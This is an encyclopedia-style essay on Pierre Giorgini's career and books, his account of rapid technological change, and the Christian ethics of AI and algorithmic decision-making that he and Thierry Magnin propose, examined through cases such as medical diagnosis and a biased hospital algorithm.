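# Pierre Giorgini on artificial intelligence, human responsibility and ethical governance

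## Giorgini's career and his account of rapid technological change

Pierre Giorgini is a French telecommunications engineer and essayist who led the Université catholique de Lille, in northern France, from 2012 to 2020. Since 2014 he has written or co-written at least eight books on how digital technology affects work, knowledge and moral choice. He argues that technology, the economy and the ways people cooperate are all changing at once, each driving the others, and so fast that he calls the change a *transition fulgurante*, a lightning-fast transition. His later writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and Christian ethics builds on this account.

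Giorgini's first career was in telecommunications. He ran a department of teaching and research at a national telecommunications institute and founded ENIC, an engineering school that later became Telecom Lille, according to Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France's *Pierre Giorgini's conference*, the notice for a lecture he gave on AI. He then moved into management at France Télécom, the national telephone company now called Orange. He was director of human resources there, according to IÉSEG School of Management's *New Rector at the Université Catholique de Lille*, and also held a post developing skills across the group, according to HEC Montréal's *President-Rector, Université Catholique de Lille*. By his own account, he was "directeur délégué" (roughly, deputy director) of Orange's innovation arm about twenty years after the human resources job. The publisher of his book *The Contributory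 Revolution* (2021) gives his title in English as Deputy Chief Executive Officer of Orange Innovation and Research, which is presumably the same job.

Giorgini later directed ISEN Lille, an engineering school within the Catholic university, and on 28 June 2012 he succeeded the economist Thérèse Lebrun as president-rector, the head of the university. Université catholique de Lille's *Notre université, une chance au cœur des transitions* (2024) shows that his successor, Patrick Scauflaire, also an engineer from industry, began his term in 2020.

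As rector, Giorgini tried out some of his own ideas. In his preface to Giorgini's *La révolution contributive* (2021), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin credits him with reorganising teaching around teams of students who teach one another, and with getting teachers to work across disciplines. Rifkin had worked with Giorgini and is sympathetic to him, but the teams he describes do follow the pattern of cooperation at the centre of Giorgini's first book. Since leaving office, Giorgini has done research at the same university, in a chair on science, technology and faith "in the age of integral ecology". Integral ecology is Pope Francis's idea that environmental, social and human questions form one problem.

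### The books

Giorgini published most of his books with Bayard, a Catholic publisher. In the foreword to *La révolution contributive*, he explains how several of his earlier books connect.

- *La transition fulgurante* (2014) describes a worldwide upheaval in technology and in cooperation. It won an ethics prize in 2015.
- Giorgini and Vaillant's *La fulgurante recréation* (2016) continues that description, under a subtitle about new places and paths. One library record names Nicolas Vaillant as an author, while another gives the book to Giorgini alone.
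- *Au crépuscule des lieux* (2016), "At the twilight of places", is about the loss of place, and Giorgini means psychological, symbolic and social places as well as geographical ones. He thinks the loss sets people looking for meaning and building new places to find it in.
- *La tentation d'Eugénie* (2018) includes, by Giorgini's later summary, a long critique of purely technical answers to ecological damage, such as scattering diamond dust in the atmosphere or adapting human bodies to a degraded planet. A national academy gave it a special prize, which the university announced in *Pierre Giorgini distingué pour La Tentation d'Eugénie* (2018).
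- *La crise de la joie* (2020) returns to the new places as a source of hope and joy. Its subtitle asks whether it might be enough to listen to the living world.
- *La révolution contributive* (2021) looks for the roots of the upheaval in the way science produces knowledge. Giorgini wants a technology that works with living systems and takes them as its model, and he warns against any attempt to master them.
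- *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme* (2021), which he wrote with the priest and physicist Thierry Magnin, offers a Christian view of the ethics of AI and very large data sets.
- Giorgini, Blondelle and Scauflaire's *Intelligence artificielle et éducation* (2025) deals with how students can still learn to think and act in an age of AI, and with what teachers should do with AI in their own methods.

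### Computing power and the technologies around it

Giorgini summarized his 2014 thesis in a talk that November at the Semaines sociales de France, an annual meeting on Catholic social thought founded in 1904. The proceedings, Semaines sociales de France's *L'homme et les technosciences, le défi* (2015), record that the 89th session took place at Giorgini's own university and that he helped plan it. Its theme was the "technosciences", research in which knowing a thing has become inseparable from making or remaking it; biotechnology is the usual example. The journalist and essayist Jean-Claude Guillebaud replied to the talk, and the transcript of the talk and reply, Giorgini and Guillebaud's *La transition fulgurante* (2014), has the same title as Giorgini's book.

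Giorgini placed computing power at the "heart of the reactor". He said people forget that it has grown exponentially, with each step multiplying the last. By his figures, a chip a quarter the size of a piece of confetti could perform a thousand billion operations a second. He expected schoolchildren to carry holographic discs soon, each holding 4,000 billion characters. A multilayer version would hold ten times as many, which he equated with the national library in Paris. Neither disc came into use among schoolchildren. He also compared a 1962 satellite broadcast between continents, which had 27 minutes of airtime, with a single transatlantic cable that could now carry ten million high-definition television channels at once.

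These figures show an enormous change of scale, but they do not establish that the growth was exponential, because only the television example has a starting date, and two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential curve. Giorgini is still right about the exponential growth, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades.

Around this core he placed a set of technologies that computing makes possible or speeds up. He spoke of seven factors that combine with one another, though he did not number them consistently and the groups overlap. He began with the augmented human being. Google's smart glasses could overlay the whole internet on what the wearer sees, and a prosthetic arm could respond to the wearer's nerve and muscle signals and recognise the shape of what it grasped. He also described machines becoming more like people, such as a Korean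 robot that rented for 97,000 dollars a year and could do about 80% of a skilled worker's tasks. He based forecasts about employment on such cases.

Giorgini then used virtual reality and 3D printing to explain more specifically how one technology contributes to another. An engineer can start with only an intuition, build a three-dimensional model of it, and let the software calculate how each choice affects the design. Giorgini had recently seen this at Thales, the French defence and electronics company. In a fab lab, a workshop with shared digital tools, an architect can print a scale model of a building almost at once, and other people can then handle and change it. Giorgini thought this altered the relation between the abstract and the concrete, because an idea becomes an object early enough for several people to design it together. He also described a Chinese builder who ground up salvaged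 materials and printed a house from them, and home printers that cost less than 200 dollars.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, also brings together electronics, biology and chemistry, which Giorgini called the three great sciences of the first two industrial revolutions. When researchers in all three fields work on the same molecules, those in one field can use results from another. Tiny drones can fly only because engineers have fitted nano-batteries into their wings. Giorgini said Brazilian researchers had made a plant that glows at night like a glow-worm, and that others hoped to use micro-algae to capture carbon dioxide and turn it into fuel.

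The standard name for this merging is NBIC convergence, after nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. The term reflects the argument that each field contributes to the others. Nanotechnology gives access to matter at the scale where living and non-living things have the same building blocks, biotechnology works on the living ones, information technology models and controls the process, and cognitive science extends the reach of the other three to the brain and the mind. In the Giorgini and Guillebaud transcript, only Guillebaud uses the term, when referring to a 2002 American report that he said Giorgini discusses in his book. Laurent Ulrich, the archbishop of Lille, opened the session by attributing the lightning transition to the combination of the technologies of biology, information and knowledge. The speakers listed different fields, but all held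 that the combination matters more than any single field, and Giorgini's thesis depends only on that shared view.

His last technical group is connected objects. An object with a little computing power can do more once it exchanges information with others, and the network as a whole then behaves intelligently in a way that no single part does. He imagined thousands of small driverless vehicles, with two, four or six seats, coordinating among themselves and replacing public transport. He took a second example from Rifkin, who expects households to produce, store and consume their own energy through "smart grids", networks in which the equipment coordinates supply and demand automatically.

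### From pyramids to meshed cooperation

Giorgini had already begun to describe a way of organising in his account of connected objects, and he then applied it to people. He argued that the second industrial revolution trained everyone to think in a few shapes: the tree or pyramid; the star, in which a centre coordinates a periphery; and the flow from supplier to customer that quality managers draw. He found these shapes nearly everywhere, in management and even in the organisation of society.

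The internet favours a different kind of network, which he calls the *mode coopératif maillé*, or meshed cooperation, in which every member has the same status and both produces and consumes information. The vocabulary comes from telecommunications engineering. In a star network, everyone is cut off if the centre fails, while in a mesh the traffic can take another route. Applied to society, the mesh means that people no longer need an intermediary to act together.

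Giorgini's examples come from many fields. In crowdfunding, people spontaneously pool money for a project, sometimes with no bank or other intermediary. Students study cases together and work out solutions in networks. He also includes barter groups, local currencies, bitcoin and a car that Fiat designed in Brazil with 17,000 "co-creators".

The Fiat car fits the concept less neatly than Giorgini suggests. Thousands of people contributed ideas to a design that a closed team of engineers would once have produced alone, but he did not explain who chose among those ideas. If Fiat did, the network still had a centre and was closer to a large star network than to a mesh of equals. Bitcoin and barter groups come nearer to his definition. He recognised one drawback of removing intermediaries, which is that they also regulate and set norms that protect the most vulnerable people.

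By 2021 Giorgini had renamed his contrast between the pyramid and the mesh, and extended it from human groups to science and living organisms. In *La révolution contributive* the pyramid becomes an "exodistributive" system, in which an intelligent subject stands outside the system, models it, and imposes orders and rules to make it reach a goal. The mesh becomes an "endocontributive" system, whose components share the intelligence among themselves and contribute to the purpose of the whole. He had also become less hopeful about the internet. He wrote that the old dream of technology freeing people from mass uniformity had not come true, despite undeniable progress and some early signs. In his view, technical standards, including those that come with AI, were still pushing human behaviour towards the most probable patterns.

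### Why he calls the change systemic

Giorgini also borrowed from the economist Edmund Phelps the idea of a shift from an economy of productive efficiency to one of creative intensity, and he supported it with an anecdote from his own career. As head of human resources at France Télécom, he would spend an hour of a job interview on the candidate's academic record and often forgot to fill in the boxes for human qualities and openness to art. Twenty years later, when Orange was under pressure from its competitor Free, he and his colleagues in innovation began looking for people with artistic interests and experience abroad. The anecdote is weak evidence about a whole economy, but it shows that the thesis comes from a manager's experience of a company whose market had changed.

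Giorgini uses "systemic" to mean that every element acts on every other. New technologies make it easier to cooperate without intermediaries. People who cooperate this way find new uses for the technologies, which then become harder to give up. He illustrated the loop with the telephone. Some families at first opposed it because they feared relatives would stop meeting on Sundays, but social life was reorganised around the telephone, and it is now very difficult to manage without one.

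In the talk he also called this mutual action "entropy", which is not what physicists mean by the word, though his thesis does not depend on it. In *La révolution contributive* he uses the word in a sense closer to the usual one, as a measure of how disorganised or unpredictable a system is.

The causal claim raises a harder problem. Giorgini puts computing power at the heart of the reactor, which makes it the prime mover, but he also says that the surrounding developments stimulate it. Both can be true if computing started the process and feedback loops now sustain it. But he did not measure any of these loops, and when every development drives the others, it is hard to say what observation would count against his account. He offers a set of plausible links, each with an example. Some are well supported, like the one from digital design to printing, but the step from networked machines to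 a society of equals is much more speculative.

Giorgini said that his vision "must be contestable and contested", and compared himself to the Facteur Cheval, the country postman who built a palace out of stones he had picked up on his rounds. The second half of the 2014 book consists of counterpoints from other disciplines. When Guillebaud objected, among other things, that the technological transition was only one of several upheavals under way, Giorgini said he agreed with nearly all of the criticism. He described his picture as "partiale et partielle", both biased and incomplete, and meant it to prompt other people to develop their own thinking in its gaps.

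In 2021, Giorgini wrote that he had remained dissatisfied with his first books because they had dealt with the symptoms of the upheaval and not its sources. Jérôme Vignon, the president of the Semaines sociales, had already suggested in his preface to *La transition fulgurante* that the real revolution was in knowledge. Giorgini therefore asked what had changed in the way people, and especially scientists, come to know things that could produce a transformation of this size.

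## Prediction without understanding, and what it does to human control

In *Vers une civilisation de l'algorithme*, Giorgini and Magnin argue that scientists increasingly use computers to predict things they cannot explain. In the book's Brazilian edition, *Entrando na civilização de algoritmos*, Giorgini and Magnin (2022) argue that this changes how a whole society relates to truth.

1. Many of the systems that scientists study have too many interacting parts for anyone to work out their behaviour with equations.
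2. AI programs that process very large data sets look for correlations between those parts, and not for causes.
3. Scientists can therefore predict what a system will do without knowing why.
4. The digital tool, which used to be the scientist's "assistant", becomes the "pilot".
5. People come to accept what the machine predicts as true, and then as just.
6. Human control and responsibility weaken.

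Giorgini and Magnin call the society at the end of this chain an "algorithmic civilisation", a deliberately strong word. They start from a dictionary definition of civilisation as the set of opinions and customs that result from the interaction of industry, religion, the fine arts and the sciences. They add digital technology because they think it has changed how science and industry fit together. They see an opportunity in this as well as a risk, and grant that AI already provides powerful services.

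### Correlations in place of causes

The book treats models of inert and living systems separately, and the claim about equations is much stronger for the living ones. Meteorologists know the physics of moving air and cannot solve the equations exactly, but for decades they have used computers to approximate the solution step by step. Nobody has comparable equations for the bacteria in the human gut, one of Giorgini and Magnin's medical examples. Hundreds of species there affect one another and respond to diet, drugs and the immune system.

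Suppose researchers measure the amounts of various bacteria in samples from several thousand people, some of whom have a bowel disease, and record each person's diagnosis. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded diagnoses, and the researchers then test it on other people. If it does well, they have a useful predictor, but they still do not know whether the bacteria cause the disease or the disease changes the bacteria. A drug that the patients already take might also have changed the bacteria, in which case the program has learned to recognise the treatment. It would then fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

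Research that starts from patterns like these rather than from a hypothesis about causes is called data-driven science. Chris Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the American magazine *Wired*, welcomed it in 2008 and argued that science could advance without coherent models or unified theories. Giorgini and Magnin are much less enthusiastic. They contrast it with the work of a scientist who looks for truths, even provisional ones, and establishes them through hypotheses, theories and critical experiments.

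That contrast is a bit too sharp. Trying a program on new patients is also a critical test, though of the prediction rather than an explanation. Medicine also relied on unexplained regularities long before AI. Doctors gave aspirin for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it acts. AI is new in that a program can find regularities among thousands of variables at once, which no person could have noticed.

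The missing explanation matters most when someone wants to change the system. A falling barometer predicts rain, but nobody can stop the rain by pushing the needle back up. Similarly, a correlation with gut bacteria may be enough for a diagnosis but a poor reason to alter the bacteria. Giorgini and Magnin worry about such cases. They mention machine learning that directs biotechnology, where the product is a modified living thing, and machine learning in economics and finance.

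### From assistant to pilot

Giorgini and Magnin say that digital technology changes its status when it yields predictions that scientists could not conceive without it. It then steers technological achievements that scientists themselves understand less and less. The book's English terms "data-assisted science" and "data-driven science" seem to mark the same contrast.

Their test counts too many tools as pilots. In the book they compare digital tools to telescopes. Galileo could hardly have conceived of Jupiter's moons without a telescope, but it did not pilot his research. A better test is whether the tool's output determines what happens next. If a program ranks ten thousand molecules and chemists try the top twenty, the program has a large influence, but the chemists chose the disease and can try other molecules. A trading program that buys and sells without human approval is much closer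 to a pilot. On this view, people turn a tool into a pilot by letting its output determine what happens next, and they could do this even with a tool they fully understood.

Márcio Fabri dos Anjos, the bioethicist who wrote the presentation to the Brazilian edition, says that instruments come to pilot human beings. Giorgini and Magnin are more cautious in their introduction, where they describe technology as being piloted, but they write in the preface that algorithms sometimes direct people's lives.

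Their best-known example is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie a year later. They call the win a media symbol and admit that little depended on the game itself. They say the machine won because it had taken in more combinations of play than a human and calculated faster and more accurately. They also treat the win as a symptom of people losing the control they want to keep over machines.

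The explanation does not support the diagnosis, because speed and accuracy alone do not put a machine beyond human control. A pocket calculator is faster and more accurate than any person, and people still control it. AlphaGo was hard to follow because its engineers could not work out the reasons for a move from the numbers inside it. It had learned to estimate which positions were promising, first from human games and then from a huge number of games against itself. AlphaGo therefore illustrates prediction without understanding, but it is a poor example of a system too complex for equations, since the rules of Go are completely known.

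### When a prediction counts as true, and then as just

Giorgini and Magnin expect truth predicted by digital technology to replace classical scientific truth, and they think a similar change is already well under way in economic and social life. They write that in an algorithmic civilisation, what is true and just is no longer demonstrated by people but imposed through statistics from machines.

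A recent result in mathematics is a clear counterexample. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas differ only in that the determinant subtracts some of the products that the permanent adds. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the determinant grows polynomially, which means roughly as a fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that the permanent cannot be computed with only polynomially many.

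Giorgini and Magnin's argument conflates how people find a result with what justifies it. A program can suggest that a certain bacterium causes a disease, and researchers can then test this in a controlled trial. Giorgini and Magnin's warning applies when nobody runs the trial, because it is slow or expensive or because the prediction is already useful enough. This will happen often, since medicine and economics have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Part of the worry also applies to mathematics, where people can now be certain that a theorem is true some time before anyone understands why.

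The step from the true to the just is the weakest in the chain. Giorgini and Magnin include it in their definition of algorithmic civilisation, but they give no separate argument for it in the introduction. The French word *juste* can mean either "fair" or "accurate", which makes the step sound more natural than it is. A bank's program might correctly predict that people in one district repay their loans less often, but it does not follow that the bank is fair to a careful applicant from that district when it rejects her. That conclusion also requires the premise that a bank may judge a person by her neighbours' record, which repayment data cannot establish.

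Giorgini and Magnin would presumably agree, because they fear that people will stop noticing the gap. Supporting that prediction would take evidence about how people behave, such as how often loan officers overrule a score.

Giorgini's other book of 2021 suggests how the gap might become hard to see. In it he lists shopping among the habits that technical standards push towards the most probable, and he takes from the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil the idea that human activities have to undergo a kind of "sterilisation" before algorithms can handle them. A prediction might then come true partly because people had adapted to it. If the bank refuses the whole district, local businesses fail for lack of credit. The next year's figures then confirm the score, and anyone who objects has to argue against data that the prediction helped to produce.

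### Who decides in a diagnosis

In the preface, Giorgini and Magnin ask what control people will have over medical diagnoses once nobody can know all the mechanisms behind them. They don't answer the question there, so working through a case helps.

A patient has had abdominal pain for months and has lost weight. Her doctor suspects an inflammatory bowel disease. A diagnostic program ranks a cancer first and gives no reason that the doctor can check. The doctor formally makes the decision, since she orders and signs for the treatment. She could rely on her own reading of the case or on the program's record in similar cases. The record is a reasonable basis, and doctors already trust laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not reproduce. But it covers patients in general, and she needs to know whether this patient is like them. If the patient had been dieting, the doctor could discount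 a result that relied heavily on the weight loss, but without an explanation she cannot tell whether it did.

Suppose the diagnosis is wrong. If the doctor followed the program, everyone has a partial excuse. She relied on a tool with a good record, the hospital bought it in good faith, and the developer had said that a doctor must review every result. If she overruled it, she bears the blame alone, and the file shows that she ignored the better predictor. It is therefore safer for her to agree with the program. She remains formally responsible but loses much of her practical freedom to disagree. This is probably the best version of Giorgini and Magnin's concern.

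The pressure to agree with the programs grows as they get better. Suppose that, over a hundred hard cases, the doctor would be right 40 times if she always kept to her own view and 80 times if she always deferred to the program. Overruling it could help in at most the 20 cases it gets wrong, and only if she can tell which ones they are. Overruling it at random would make the results worse. A human "in the loop" is therefore a weak safeguard unless she has some evidence of when the program is wrong.

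A record like that would be a good reason to give the program a much larger role in diagnosis. It would be a weaker reason to let the program decide on treatment, because whether a frail person should have chemotherapy depends partly on what she wants from the time she has left.

Dos Anjos raises a different difficulty in his presentation, perhaps without meaning to, when he cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Experienced doctors often recognise an illness before they can say how, so it would be odd to reject a program merely because it cannot explain its results. Unlike a program, however, a doctor can be questioned by colleagues and can lose her licence.

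### Whether machines think or decide

Giorgini gives no direct answer to this in the preface and introduction he wrote with Magnin. They put "intelligent" in quotation marks when they write about machines, and when they describe AlphaGo they mention only the number of combinations and the speed and accuracy of calculation. Both choices suggest that they see a powerful calculator and not a mind. However, they also use verbs for something that decides, at least in its effects, when they write that algorithms regulate, influence and direct, and that machine learning commands whole fields of research.

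His other work does not settle the matter. Université Polytechnique Hauts-de-France referred to systems "making autonomous decisions" in its notice for his lecture on AI, but that is the university's phrase. In the 2025 book on education, Giorgini and colleagues treat knowing how to think and knowing how to act as abilities that learners must acquire, which leaves open whether a machine could have them. He has also used "intelligent" loosely, for instance to describe networks of connected objects.

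His argument about control does not depend on whether the program thinks or only calculates, because the doctor in the example loses her freedom to disagree either way. The question matters more for responsibility. If a machine only calculates, it cannot be to blame for anything, and some person or institution has to answer for every error. That conclusion would suit Giorgini and Magnin, but they would need a better argument that machines only calculate than the one they give for AlphaGo. A machine could calculate faster than people and also think, so its speed does not settle the question. An impressive result, such as a new proof, also does not show that a model has experiences or a conscience, which responsibility may require.

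### Control without full understanding

Driverless cars, the remaining example in the preface, show that people can control things they do not fully understand. Riders managed horses for thousands of years with no knowledge of a horse's brain. They needed to predict roughly what the animal would do and be able to stop it in time. The engineers of a driverless car may not know why it classified a shape as a pedestrian, but they can keep it to streets they have mapped, cap its speed and make it pull over when a sensor fails. Control has passed from the person in the seat to the people who set these limits. It may become harder to say who is responsible for a crash, because more people contributed to it.

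Limits like these work only while people can enforce them. If people are safe mainly because a machine cannot yet do much harm, rather than because the limits are good, they become less safe as the machine improves. This is a stronger argument for Giorgini and Magnin's worry about control than their own examples, none of which shows people unable to stop a machine.

It is also unclear how much control Giorgini wants people to have. The publisher of *The Contributory Revolution* describes his aim as moving from "the arrogance of mastery to the humility of influence and alliance". If he fears losing responsibility rather than command, he can consistently want scientists to give up mastering living systems and still worry about a technology that makes mastery impossible. People would then influence systems they cannot fully direct and still answer for what they do to those systems. Giorgini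 and Magnin draw on Christian theology to explain why people have this responsibility, and to whom.

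## The Christian ethics Giorgini and Magnin propose for digital technology

Giorgini and Magnin take their idea of responsibility from the creation account in Genesis, where God makes man and woman in his image and settles the first man in a garden to "till" and "keep" it. These verbs give people permission to work on the world and a duty to look after it. Giorgini and Magnin call humans "co-creators" because they share in a creation that is still going on. People may therefore build a gene-editing tool or a diagnostic program, but they answer for it to God and to everyone it affects.

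Magnin (2024) later developed this idea without Giorgini in *Quelques repères de la pensée sociale chrétienne devant la révolution numérique*. He places digital technology within the theology of continuous creation, in which God is still creating the world. He includes human influence on nature and on humanity's own evolution in this process. That is quite a permissive starting point for a Catholic priest, since it seems to leave room for altering the human body. The limit he sets is human dignity, which he links to the old Christian view of a person as body, soul and spirit. He argues that recent findings about how biology, psychology and spiritual practice affect one another "resonate" with that view. The findings offer little support beyond that, because evidence that prayer lowers blood pressure, for example, would not show that people have a spirit.

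"Co-creator" is a risky word because it could suggest that anything people make is good. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner preferred "created co-creator", as a reminder that humans are creatures too. Both terms imply that engineers may make things and must answer for them, but neither helps engineers decide what to make. Giorgini and Magnin turn to the Covenant for that guidance.

### The Covenant and proactive ethics

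Giorgini and Magnin describe the Covenant as the source of all ethical discernment. In the Bible, a covenant is a lasting bond that includes promises. God makes one with Noah and every living creature after the Flood, and others with Abraham and with the people of Israel. Discernment, in Catholic usage, is the careful weighing of a particular choice that no rule settles in advance.

Marriage gives a rough idea of how a bond can guide such a choice. Wedding vows contain no rule about accepting a job abroad, but a husband offered one knows whom he has to consider and what he has promised. Similarly, a hospital considering a diagnostic program may find no rule about buying it, but it can ask what it owes its patients and whether it could still keep those promises.

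Giorgini and Magnin also want to replace a "defensive" and "reductionist" ethics with a "proactive" one. A defensive ethics committee checks whether a nearly finished project crosses a forbidden line. In a proactive approach, ethical questions help decide what the engineers build. This change does not follow from the Covenant alone, since the best-known text of the covenant with Israel, the Ten Commandments, consists mostly of prohibitions. Prohibitions also protect people who have no say in how a company designs its product, so proactive ethics is more convincing as an addition to them than as a replacement.

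This ethics also has to include the decision not to build something. The book has a chapter on the temptations of Christ and what they suggest about technology and evil. In the Gospel of Matthew, the devil invites Jesus to turn stones into bread, to jump from the temple so that angels will catch him, and to accept all the kingdoms of the world in return for worship. Jesus refuses each time. The first temptation is the most interesting for engineers, because making bread for a hungry man does not obviously harm anyone.

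### Integral ecology and the seven bases

Giorgini and Magnin use Pope Francis's integral ecology to assess projects. *Sciences, Technosciences and Faith in the Era of Integral Ecology* (2024), the announcement of a conference in Lille, describes Francis as responding to damage to nature and the suffering of the poor together. The organisers also pointed to Orthodox and Protestant versions of integral ecology.

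Integral ecology requires designers to consider more of a project's effects. Suppose a company plans an AI service that reads medical scans. A narrow review would check its accuracy and its handling of patients' data. A review based on integral ecology would also look at the electricity and water its data centre uses, the pay of the people who label the scans, and whether poor districts get the service at all. The weakness of this approach is that it provides no way to weigh these considerations against each other. If the service saves lives in the city but its data centre strains a village's water supply, the company must consider both, with no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other.

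Giorgini and Magnin finish with seven "structural ethical bases" of Christian social thought for the digital technosciences. They ground these in integral ecology, and dos Anjos, in his presentation, describes their purpose as defending and promoting human life and its environment, with dignity, sustainability and good quality. Their introduction does not give the wording of the seven, so it is unclear whether they are principles, such as solidarity, or procedures, such as a review before launch.

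### Teilhard's hope and Ellul's suspicion

The book devotes chapters to two French thinkers with very different views of technology. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, thought evolution was moving towards greater complexity and greater consciousness. In his view, life had covered the earth with a biosphere, and human thought was now covering it with a "noosphere", a layer of minds in ever closer contact. By 1947 he counted radio, television and the first electronic computers among the things joining those minds together. Giorgini and Magnin discuss the noosphere using three of his terms. "Socialisation" is people joining together, "personalisation" is each of them becoming more fully a person, and "amorisation" is the growth of love between them. Teilhard believed the three belonged together because a true union makes its members more distinct.

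Teilhard remains important at Giorgini's university, Université Catholique de Lille. Its *Sciences, technosciences et foi, à l'heure de l'écologie intégrale* (2024), the programme of the same Lille conference, includes a paper on Teilhard's view of Christ as a motive for healing the earth and another that applies his theology to "Techno Sapiens".

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994), a Protestant theologian and social thinker from Bordeaux, was far more suspicious. He argued that modern technology grows by its own logic of efficiency, with each technique creating problems that people solve with more technique, until nobody is really choosing. At 23 he was already calling for an "ascetic city" in a manifesto with his friend Bernard Charbonneau, according to a chapter on him in *Impactos e Desafios da Digitalização do Mundo do Trabalho*, a Brazilian book about digital technology and work. His answer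 in *Théologie et technique*, the work that Giorgini and Magnin discuss, was an ethics of "non-power", in which people choose not to do things they are able to do.

Teilhard's and Ellul's views are hard to combine. Faced with a plan to pool the medical records of a billion people, a follower of Teilhard could see humanity learning to think together. A follower of Ellul would ask whether anyone could still refuse to take part, and would expect that within a few years no one could. Teilhard and Ellul also disagree about Genesis. Ellul argued that creation was already complete in Eden, that Adam needed no technology there, and that technology belongs to the world after the Fall. If he was right, humans are not co-creators in Giorgini and Magnin's sense.

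Ellul's thought is also a problem for proactive ethics, which assumes that people can steer technology. If they can't, well-meaning committees mostly approve what would have happened anyway. Giorgini and Magnin seem closer to Teilhard, because they devote the fifth part of the book, after the chapters on Ellul and on evil, to a "positive and proactive" Christian view.

Teilhard's three terms do, however, contain a useful warning that a network can bring people together without making any of them more of a person. In his terms, Giorgini's complaint about technical standards is about socialisation without personalisation, and a Teilhardian has as much reason as Ellul to make it.

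French Catholics still held both attitudes in 2025, when the Semaines sociales, the annual meeting where Giorgini had presented his first book, took AI as its theme. Semaines sociales de France's *La révolution de l'IA, un défi éthique et démocratique* (2026) records that the organisation's president, Isabelle de Gaulmyn, named Ellul as one of the session's three patrons. Another was "Jimmy", a boy with Down's syndrome whose father had told her how much AI had helped his son become more independent. A general policy of non-power would make life harder for Jimmy.

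### An algorithm that allocates care

A well-studied case from American hospitals is a good test of the parts of this ethics that Giorgini and Magnin do set out. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examines a commercial program that the hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and the hospitals treated that cost as a measure of need.

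The program did not use race. But the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score. Of the patients who scored high enough for the program to put them forward automatically, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be put forward.

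This program would probably have been acceptable under a purely defensive ethics, because its developers had obeyed the obvious prohibition against using race. The fault was in the choice of what to predict, which is the kind of decision that proactive ethics is supposed to cover. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the measured bias fell by 84%. The co-creator idea also rightly places responsibility on the people who chose cost as the target and the hospitals that accepted it, rather than on the data.

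Integral ecology draws attention to why poor patients were missing from the spending figures, including transport, working hours and insurance, which a hospital might otherwise consider outside its responsibility. The Covenant is harder to apply. If a hospital has a bond with each patient, it owes something to those the program ranks low, and at the least a person should hear their case. The hospitals asked doctors to consider patients with middling scores, which left some room for discernment, but a very sick patient with a low score could easily go unnoticed.

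These criteria do not settle how to share out scarce places. If a hospital has a hundred places for nursing care, it could give them to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most, who are often different people. Concern for the poor is a reason to favour some patients, but it does not determine how much priority they should get. The Christian framework fits the case well, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault, and a way to reduce it, without using theology.

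### What the Church's own texts add

Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Giannini (2026), in *La macchina mutevole e l'uomo*, quotes several passages from it that could apply to the hospital program. Leo writes that "we cannot consider AI morally neutral", because every technical artefact carries choices about what it measures, what it ignores, what it optimises and how it classifies people. He also warns that when an algorithm selects who is deserving, "injustice becomes silent". The injustice in the hospitals' case was silent because it came to light only when researchers compared the scores with patients' actual health. Giorgini and Magnin share Leo's concern about neutrality, since they asked in 2021 whether algorithms are neutral. In the passages Giannini quotes, Leo puts more weight on power. He warns that it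 becomes opaque and escapes public control when a few companies hold it.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, starts from the same verses of Genesis as Giorgini and Magnin. Even the idea behind "co-creator" is fairly traditional, because the Catechism of the Catholic Church already describes work as a collaboration with God in perfecting the visible creation. The Vatican also comes close to discernment when it asks people to judge each use of AI in its own context, by whether it promotes human dignity, the vocation of the person and the common good.

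The Vatican differs on timing, though. It accepts that the effects of a technology "may not always be predictable from their inception", and expects society to respond as they become clearer. This is a fair objection to relying on proactive ethics alone. Nobody had to be careless for the hospital program to go wrong, and a sincere ethical discussion at the design stage might well have missed the problem, so someone also has to keep checking the results.

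Catholic writers on the note are firmer than Giorgini and Magnin about what a machine is. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, an article for the Vatican's newspaper, summarises the note's position as being that AI performs tasks but cannot think. Fermanian and Rak, in *Mettre l'Intelligence Artificielle à sa juste place*, an editorial for the Catholic journal *Communio*, support a similar view with a medieval distinction between reason, which analyses and solves problems, and intellect, which grasps things more directly and can reach beyond the visible world. They hold that no machine will ever have intellect.

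Resting human responsibility on this would be unwise, because claims about what machines will never do have a poor record. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and someone who bases human dignity on hard thinking has to keep revising which kinds of thinking only humans can do. Leo's version is safer, because it does not depend on which problems machines can solve. In the encyclical, as Giannini quotes it, he points out that these systems have no body, do not live through joy and pain, and do not mature in relationships.

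Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025) reproduces another passage of the note, a warning against giving AI "undue worth" that is supported by a biblical attack on idols. The worry is that people will trust and serve something they made themselves. Giorgini and Magnin's account of an algorithmic civilisation can be read as a secular description of the same mistake.

Leo's message to the 2025 Semaines sociales comes closest of these texts to Giorgini's worry about control. According to Semaines sociales de France, the pope sees a "grave risk" in delegating decisions that affect people's lives to algorithmic processes, and says that a future in which technology replaces personal responsibility does not fit a Christian vision of the human being. He proposes that people ask whether any innovation favours justice, strengthens solidarity and respects each person's dignity.

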